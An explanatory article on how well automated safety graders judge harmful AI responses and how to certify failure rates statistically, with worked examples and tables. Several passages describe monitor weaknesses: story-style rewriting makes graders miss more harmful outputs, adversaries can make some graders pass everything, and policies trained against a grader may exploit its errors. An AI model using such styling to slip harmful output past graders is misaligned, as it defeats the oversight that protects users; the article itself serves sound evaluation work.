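*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety graders: the classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark, Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. It used 100 responses from JailbreakBench, a public collection of requests and responses that three people had each labelled harmful or safe. Half of the 100 were harmful by majority vote.

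They then had another language model rewrite every response as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels agreed with them at least 99% of the time. The graders were less consistent:

| Grader | Harmful missed: original | Bullets | News | Story | Safe flagged: original → story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
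| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% → 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% → 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% → 6% |

HarmBench's classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful responses when they were written in the story style, an increase of 24 percentage points that is too large to put down to chance. WildGuard missed five more, which could be chance. Three of the graders flagged fewer harmful and safe responses in this style, while Llama Guard 3 became stricter.

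Such shifts can make one model look safer than another. Suppose two models each give harmful responses to 20% of test requests, but one writes plainly and the other writes stories. At the rates in the table, HarmBench's classifier would flag 35% of the first model's responses and 24% of the second's. Eiras and colleagues also found that someone deliberately trying to fool graders can get some of them to pass every harmful output.

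### Evidence from 2026

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels. The responses came from four open models that the researchers had tried to provoke into harmful behaviour. On a balanced subset, the graders did only slightly better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's responses to undisguised harmful requests and 58% of another's.

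These figures make the graders look worse than they would in ordinary use. To save money, the researchers had people label only responses that a fifth automated grader had flagged as unsafe. The data therefore included few plain refusals, which are common and easy to recognise, and every safe response in it was one that the fifth grader had misjudged. But safety tests count flagged responses as failures, so the result is a serious problem for published failure rates.

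Repeated attempts make false positives a bigger problem. Suppose a test draws 100 responses to each request and counts the request as a failure if the grader flags any of them. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would fail a perfectly safe model on 63% of requests. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack method that appeared most successful relied on many attempts, and it became the least successful once the researchers allowed for false positives.

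Adding graders did not solve this. For some kinds of request, the four graders were almost unanimous but wrong, much like the panel of nine judges that agreed on mistaken labels.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders, including the newer Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, on Chinese responses from four models. None had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms, and some ways of disguising a harmful request made all seven miss more. The reference labels came largely from stronger language models. Where three of those models agreed, people checked only a fifth of the labels, so the study may not detect errors that the reference models and the graders share. Neither 2026 study repeated the test of rewriting the same response in a new style, so it is unclear how much newer graders have improved on it.

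### Reading a validation table

Researchers who rely on a grader often report how well it matched people on a sample, but the error rates they report can be easy to misread. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade 1,440 responses by three leading models to harmful requests in English and Hausa. Two experts checked 270 of them. The paper reports 234 matches, a precision of 94.4%, a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%. It explains the last figure as meaning that the grader missed one violation in ten.

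But 9.6% is 26 out of all 270 responses, safe ones included. The share of violations missed has only the harmful responses in its denominator. The number of harmful responses can be worked out from the precision, which is the share of flagged responses that really were harmful. If the grader correctly flagged x responses and wrongly flagged 10, then

x / (x + 10) = 0.944

so x is between 167 and 170. The paper also gives a kappa of 0.692, which fits 167:

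| | People: harmful | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 167 | 10 | 177 |
| Grader: safe | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Total | 193 | 77 | 270 |

The grader therefore missed 26 of 193 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 of 77 safe ones, about 13% in each case. The false-positive rate is more than three times the reported one.

This reconstruction assumes that the 26 misses and 10 false alarms are counts out of 270, which is likely because they and the 234 matches add up to 270. It also assumes that the precision comes from the same sample and that the experts' labels are correct. Said and Sani describe the kappa as agreement between the two experts, but it exactly equals the agreement between the grader and people calculated from this table, so they may have mislabelled it. Ignoring the kappa and using 170 instead of 167 would change both error rates by less than one percentage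 point.

Even with the right denominator, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed is about 9% to 19%, because the sample has only 193 harmful responses. The average can also hide differences between models. On another sample of 150 responses, the Gemini grader judged 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, and GPT-4o judged 18% safe. The two graders gave Claude 4.5 Opus the same score. Said and Sani call this a bias towards the grader's own family. But if the sample contained 50 responses from each model, the gap is only four responses.

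### What it means to certify a model

A certificate of safety is a statistical claim that a model's failure rate, for a defined kind of use, is below a stated limit. Whoever makes the claim must choose the limit and an acceptable risk of being wrong, commonly 5%. The average scores and user preferences that led OpenAI to release its flattering GPT-4o update could not have supported such a claim.

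The simplest case needs no automated grader. People check n randomly chosen responses and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/n. A clean sample of 300 responses supports a limit of 1%, and a clean sample of 3,000 supports 0.1%. A service that gives a million responses a day could still produce up to 1,000 failures a day within the second limit. To bring that down to ten, people would have to check 300,000 responses without finding a failure.

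An automated grader could read 300,000 responses cheaply, but if it flags none, that result only bounds the rate at which it flags responses. If the grader catches a share TPR (the true positive rate) of harmful responses, the upper bound on the failure rate after n responses with no flags is 3/(n × TPR). *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader in a commercial system that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns. If it also caught a fifth of individual failures, a sample of 3,000 with no flags would support an upper bound of 0.5%, compared with 0.1% for a grader that caught every failure. If nobody has measured the TPR, a sample with no flags supports no upper bound on the failure rate.

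### Correcting for the grader's errors

Most graders flag something, and some of what they flag is safe. Let FPR be the false positive rate, the share of safe responses flagged. Then

flagged rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders. The divisor, J, also sets the strength of the learning signal from a faulty verifier. For Said and Sani's grader, which flagged 64.8% of all responses, the corrected failure rate is about 70%, so they were right to call their published rate an underestimate.

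The correction is modest there because failures were common. When failures are rare, it can change the answer completely. Suppose a grader with a TPR of 90% flags 3% of a model's responses. The estimated failure rate is

- 2.2% if the FPR is 1%;
- 1.1% if the FPR is 2%;
- zero if the FPR is 3%.

At an FPR of 4%, the formula gives a negative number. The TPR matters much less. With the FPR at 2%, lowering the TPR from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

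Failure rates this low are realistic. In Yang and colleagues' study, the four models gave unsafe responses to between 0.9% and 3.4% of undisguised risky questions. A developer would therefore have to know the FPR to within a fraction of a percentage point. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged six of the 50 safe responses in Eiras and colleagues' sample, which is compatible with an FPR anywhere from 6% to 24%.

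Measuring a false positive rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 human-labelled safe responses, and the estimated failure rate would still range from 0.6% to 1.7%. If people instead labelled 3,000 random responses from the model being tested, they could estimate a 1.1% failure rate directly, to within 0.4 percentage points. The grader therefore saves human work only if the developer can reuse its measured error rates for other models.

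Small calibration samples also make comparisons uncertain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 288 human-checked responses to correct the difference between two experimental conditions. The interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points, so the data could not show which condition had the higher rate.

### The "Noisy but Valid" test

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) build this uncertainty into a certification test in *Noisy but Valid*. The test starts from the assumption that the model is unsafe, and the model is certified only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. For example, the limit α could be 10% and the accepted risk of wrongly certifying an unsafe model 5%.

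1. **Calibrate the grader.** People label a small random sample of the model's responses, and the grader labels the same ones. Say people find 30 harmful responses, of which the grader catches 27, and 450 safe ones, of which it flags 9. The estimated TPR is 90% and the FPR is 2%.
2. **Grade a large sample.** The grader alone labels another 10,000 responses and flags 7.5%.
3. **Translate the limit.** A model that failed exactly 10% of the time would have a flagged rate of α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α = 10.8%.
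4. **Subtract a safety margin.** With N responses in the large sample, and h harmful and s safe responses in the small one, the threshold is

   α′ − 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/h + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/s )

The number 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk. The three terms under the root reflect uncertainty about the flagged rate, the TPR and the FPR. Here the threshold is 9.4%. The flagged rate of 7.5% is below that, so the test certifies the model.

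The full margin to subtract in step 4 is 1.4 points. Treating the grader's error rates as known would give a margin of only 0.5 points. Most of the full margin comes from the small human sample, so having the grader label a million more responses would barely reduce it.

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of certifying a model that is at or above the limit is at most the chosen 5% plus extra terms, which shrink in proportion to 1/√N, 1/√h and 1/√s. They call this a finite-sample guarantee in the abstract, but with 30 harmful responses the extra terms may not be small. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and a chatbot's responses, the rate of wrongful certification stayed close to 5%.

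The guarantee also requires that both samples be independent random draws from the use that the certificate covers, and that the human labels be correct. The developer must choose the grader on separate data, because picking whichever grader gives the best result would raise the risk of a false certificate.

The margin can fail when errors are too rare to show up in calibration. Suppose a sample contains ten harmful responses and the grader catches all of them. The estimated TPR is 100%, so the term for its uncertainty is zero. But a grader that catches only 75% of harmful responses would still catch all ten 6% of the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be inaccurate for very small samples and rare failures, and suggest using exact intervals instead.

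They also derive the condition under which the test is more likely to certify a safe model than a test using only the human labels. The table applies this condition to the example grader, assuming unlimited grader labels and a true failure rate of 60% of the limit. A ratio above 1 means the human labels alone give a more precise estimate.

| Limit | True failure rate | Variance with grader ÷ variance with human labels alone |
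|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.7 |
| 5% | 3% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 4.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 42 |

This grader helps when the limit is 10%, but at 1% it is worse than using no grader, because the uncertainty about how many false positives it produces is large compared with the number of failures it is supposed to count. Feng and colleagues' simulations used a limit of 25%, which is far too high for most decisions about harm.

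### How many human labels a grader can save

Prediction-powered inference also combines human and grader labels, but without estimating the TPR and FPR separately. It takes the share of a large sample that the grader flags and adds the average difference between human and grader labels on a small sample. It usually did better than the "Noisy but Valid" test in Feng and colleagues' experiments. With the best weighting of the two samples, it is never less precise than the human labels alone.

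Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better from the same random samples when both people and the grader give yes-or-no verdicts. The most a grader can do is multiply the effective number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the grader agrees with people no more often than the model gives a good response. A grader like this can therefore at best double the value of each human label, however many responses it reads.

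The condition is easy to meet in safety testing. If a model is safe 99% of the time, a grader must agree with people on more than 99% of its responses to escape the limit. In the earlier example with a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 2% and a failure rate of 1.1%, agreement is 97.9%. For this grader,

ρ² = true rate × (1 − true rate) × (TPR − FPR)² / (flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate)) ≈ 0.30

so 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,430. That is a useful saving, but people still have to do most of the work.

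Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and on GPT-4's verdicts in MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the grader report a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat. Larger gains are also possible when judging a response is much easier than producing it.

The limit applies to random samples, and a developer can get a more precise estimate by using the grader to choose what people read. If people labeled 1,000 of the responses that the grader in the example flagged and 3,000 of those it passed, then weighted the results by the size of each group, they would estimate the failure rate to within about 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for 4,000 responses chosen at random. A random sample would need almost 20,000 labels to be as precise. The method also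 doesn't depend on error rates measured elsewhere, because people label the tested model's own responses in both groups.

### When the model differs from the calibration data

Reusing a calibration would save much more work, because one set of human labels could serve many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that this requires the grader's error rates to stay the same from one model to the next. The experiment with rewritten responses shows that this condition can fail badly.

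Take the two models that each fail 20% of the time, and suppose a developer calibrates HarmBench's classifier on the plain writer. The TPR is 88% and the FPR is 22%. For the plain writer, the flagged rate of 35% correctly converts to a failure rate of 20%. For the model that writes stories, the flagged rate is 24%, and the same formula gives

(24% − 22%) / (88% − 22%) = 3%

The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 3%, but the true rate is 20%. With enough data, the "Noisy but Valid" test would certify that this model's failure rate is below a limit of 10%. Collecting more responses, or more labels from the plain writer, would only narrow the confidence interval around the incorrect 3% estimate.

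A change of language, topic or user can have the same effect as a change of style. So can training a policy against the grader, since the policy may learn to exploit the grader's errors. The grader that supplied the reward is therefore a poor choice for certifying the resulting policy.

The remedy is to have people label a fresh random sample of the new model's responses, including some that the grader passed. Checking only flagged responses reveals false positives but not the harmful responses that the grader missed. Human labels contain errors too. If reviewers mistakenly call 1% of safe responses harmful, a perfectly safe model will appear to give harmful responses 1% of the time.

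### Screening, comparison and regression tests

Many uses of a grader don't require an exact failure rate. One is screening, in which the grader picks out responses for people to read. The grader in the example would flag 3,000 of 100,000 responses, including about 1,020 of the 1,140 failures. Reviewers would find most of the failures by reading 3% of the responses, though about two-thirds of those they read would be safe.

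If a grader's error rates are similar for two versions of a model, it can also show which version is safer. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) checked one of its comparisons with gpt-oss-safeguard, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, and all three graders showed much the same trends. The result is therefore less likely to have come from a quirk of one grader, though all three could share a bias towards a particular style.

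Regression tests use the same idea over time. A developer runs each new version on a fixed set of requests and looks for changes in the flagged rate. With 10,000 responses per version, a rise from 3% to 4% is far larger than chance would produce. The rise could mean more failures or a new style that the grader wrongly flags. Reading some of the newly flagged responses will usually show which. An unchanged rate is weaker evidence, since the new version may fail in ways the grader cannot detect.
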